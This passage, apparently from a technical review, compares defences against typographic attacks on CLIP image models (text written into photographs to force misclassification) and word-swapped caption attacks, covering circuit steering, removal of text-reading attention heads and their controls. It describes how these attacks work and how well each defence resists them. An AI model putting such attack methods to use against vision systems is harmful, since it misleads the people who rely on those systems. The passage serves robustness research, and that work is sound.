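| Large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Small text | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Border text | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength where attack success had fallen by 90%, so the low success rates largely follow from that choice. The accuracy figures are more informative. With large text, steering recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 percentage points of accuracy that the attack had removed, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. With border text, it recovered less and lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.2 points.

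The researchers seem to have measured all three defences on photographs with large text. If so, the border result shows how well a direction learned from border text works against large text rather than border text, which could explain its greater drawbacks. The evidence is that, before steering, the attacks succeeded about equally often in all three layouts. In the earlier test of individual words, success rates differed by layout, and the 12 words with detailed results averaged 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for border text.

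Average accuracy could also hide a drop in accuracy on the class that the word names. For example, subtracting a direction learned from the word "orange" might make photographs of oranges harder to recognise. Orange is one of 1,000 classes, so misclassifying every orange would lower ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Testing the steered model on photographs of oranges would show whether this happens.

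### Steering other edges

As controls, Żukowska and colleagues steered two random sets of edges of the same size as the circuit, one of which excluded every edge in the circuit. Steering the unrestricted set reduced accuracy about as much as steering the circuit, but its effect on the attacks was weaker and less consistent. Steering the set outside the circuit hardly reduced attack success until the model's general performance was deteriorating badly. Steering these edges strongly up to the middle layers even made the attacks more successful.

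The controls are good evidence that subtracting the text direction works better at the circuit edges than at most others. They don't show that the search was necessary to find those edges. A stricter control would be to choose the edges where adding text changes the activations most, without testing their effect on the class, and steer those instead. If this worked as well as steering the circuit, measuring activation differences would be enough to find suitable edges.

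Steering also worked when Żukowska and colleagues limited it to edges that end in early layers, so some of the relevant information seems to pass through those layers. This may still be compatible with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the text-reading heads are in the second half of CLIP. They looked for heads that move information about text into the CLS token. The patch tokens could carry that information earlier, and steering could remove it before those heads receive it.

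### Weapon circuits and altered captions

Żukowska and colleagues also steered class circuits for assault rifle, revolver and rifle in a caption-retrieval test from *RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023). The test contains 5,000 photographs, their 25,000 captions, and 25,000 more captions with one word replaced, for instance "umbrella" with "gun". The model has to pick a correct caption for each photograph from all 50,000.

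To make the altered captions confusing, Park and colleagues replaced nouns that have little effect on the caption's embedding. They measured the influence of a word $w$ in a caption $C$ as

$$1-\cos\big(f(C),\,f(C\setminus w)\big),$$

where $f$ is the text encoder and $C\setminus w$ is the caption without the word. If this value is low, the embedding hardly changes when the word disappears, so it may not change much when "gun" replaces "umbrella" either. The photographs have no added text, so this is not a typographic attack.

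Żukowska and colleagues subtracted weapon directions from the activations of the image encoder at a strength of 0.4. The error rate is the share of photographs for which the model retrieves an altered caption:

| Circuit | Error rate, circuit edges | Error rate, random edges | Correct caption first, circuit edges | Correct caption first, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.68% | 11.68% | 40.42% | 40.42% |
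| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% | 42.36% | 41.69% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% | 42.01% | 41.49% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% | 43.47% | 41.95% |

Random edges produced about 40% of the reduction that the circuits did, so about 4 of the 6 or 7 percentage points are specific to the circuits. The results support Żukowska and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits concentrate the information about weapons, but not the stronger claim that this information is confined to the circuits.

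A random set of edges could include some of the circuit's edges, which might account for part of the random set's effect. The typographic experiment also used a set of edges from outside the circuit, which helped rule this out, but the researchers report no such set for the weapon circuits.

Steering also replaced many of the errors with other errors. With the assault rifle circuit, the error rate fell by 6.5 points, but the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose by only 1.9 points. Park and colleagues define the error rate by the caption ranked first. If Żukowska and colleagues did the same, the other 4.6 points are photographs for which the model instead ranked first an ordinary caption from a different photograph. Steering may make every image less similar to captions about weapons, whether or not the image shows a weapon. Testing it on photographs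 of real weapons would show whether the model can still match them to their captions.

### Removing the heads that read text

Hufe and colleagues' defence, Dyslexify, removes whole attention heads instead of subtracting a direction. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches fell on the text. They then built the circuit as follows:

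1. Rank the heads by this share of attention.
2. Take the highest-ranked head and set what it writes to the CLS token to zero, leaving its output to the patch tokens intact.
3. Keep the head in the circuit if this improves accuracy on attacked images. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue down the list until accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point, or until ten heads in a row have failed to help.

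In OpenCLIP's ViT-B, the circuit consists of 8 of the model's 144 attention heads. Removing them raised accuracy on attacked images of 100 ImageNet classes from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on clean images from 74.4% to 75.0%. Across five model sizes, accuracy on attacked images rose by 16.7 to 22.1 points, with less than one point lost on clean images. On photographs with handwritten notes, the gains reached 31 points.

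On ViT-B, Dyslexify recovered 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack, similar to Vi-CD's 69% for large text. The comparison is rough because the Vi-CD experiment used a differently trained OpenCLIP model and 1,000 classes. Dyslexify also uses one set of heads against every word, while Żukowska and colleagues extracted separate circuits for different words.

Hufe and colleagues also controlled the heads' attention to test whether the heads cause the attack. Making the heads attend more to the CLS token and less to the patches weakened the attacks, and doing the reverse strengthened them. In ViT-B, the highest-ranked head already attends more to the patches when a picture contains text, including watermarks in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

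Dyslexify lowered CLIP's accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 points, as one would expect if the heads read text. A simpler defence, which finds the text with separate software and blurs it, protected all five models better than Dyslexify, but it does not help explain how CLIP reads.

An effective defence does not identify a unique circuit either. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a different score to select text-reading heads in a larger model, ViT-H. On photographs with handwritten notes, accuracy was 53.4% with no defence, 76.3% with 15 heads suppressed and 75.9% with 24. The 24 heads included the original 15, so the other nine were unnecessary. Dyslexify also selected 24 heads in ViT-H, but reached only 68.3% on the same photographs.

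Attention to text also does not prove that a head passes on the text's meaning. In a later paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), the same group criticised Dyslexify for not checking this. They learned sparse features for each head separately and selected heads whose features respond to text. Their method averaged 70.8% accuracy across five models on the photographs with handwritten notes, compared with 68.5% for Dyslexify.

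### Does steering validate the circuit or the direction?

Żukowska and colleagues regard the steering results as causal evidence that their circuits capture real mechanisms. The results add something to the sufficiency test, because the attacks would have continued if CLIP had a second, independent route from the written word to the class.

Steering depends on the direction as well as the edges. The direction comes from the difference between images with and without text, so subtracting it could weaken the attack in many parts of the model. This is clearest in the weapon experiment, where steering random edges also reduced the errors.

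It is also unclear whether steering tests individual connections. Żukowska and colleagues describe changing the outputs of the sending components, but also say the changes apply only to edges in the circuit. Suppose head A sends information about the word to components X and Y, and the circuit includes only the edge from A to X. If steering changes what A sends to both, the attack will stop even if the edge from A to Y was responsible. The test would then show that A matters, but not that Vi-CD found the right edge.

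A more direct test, which requires no choice of direction, would take an attacked photograph and replace only the values of the circuit's edges with those from the same photograph without text. If attack success fell to nearly zero, but did not fall when researchers replaced the values of the same number of other edges, the result would support the circuit itself. Dyslexify comes closer to this test because it removes the heads' contributions without choosing a direction, whereas Rajaram and colleagues chose one using CLIP's text neurons. However, Hufe and colleagues do not report the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

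Żukowska and colleagues ran the typographic tests only on OpenCLIP, so their results cannot show whether steering works differently in a supervised model. Adding words to the photographs would probably be a poor test of the supervised ViT, which may not connect written words with its classes. A small picture of a second object would be a better distraction for both models. Researchers could paste an orange into photographs of dogs, extract the circuit that leads each model to predict "orange", and compare how much accuracy each model loses when steering suppresses that prediction equally well in both.
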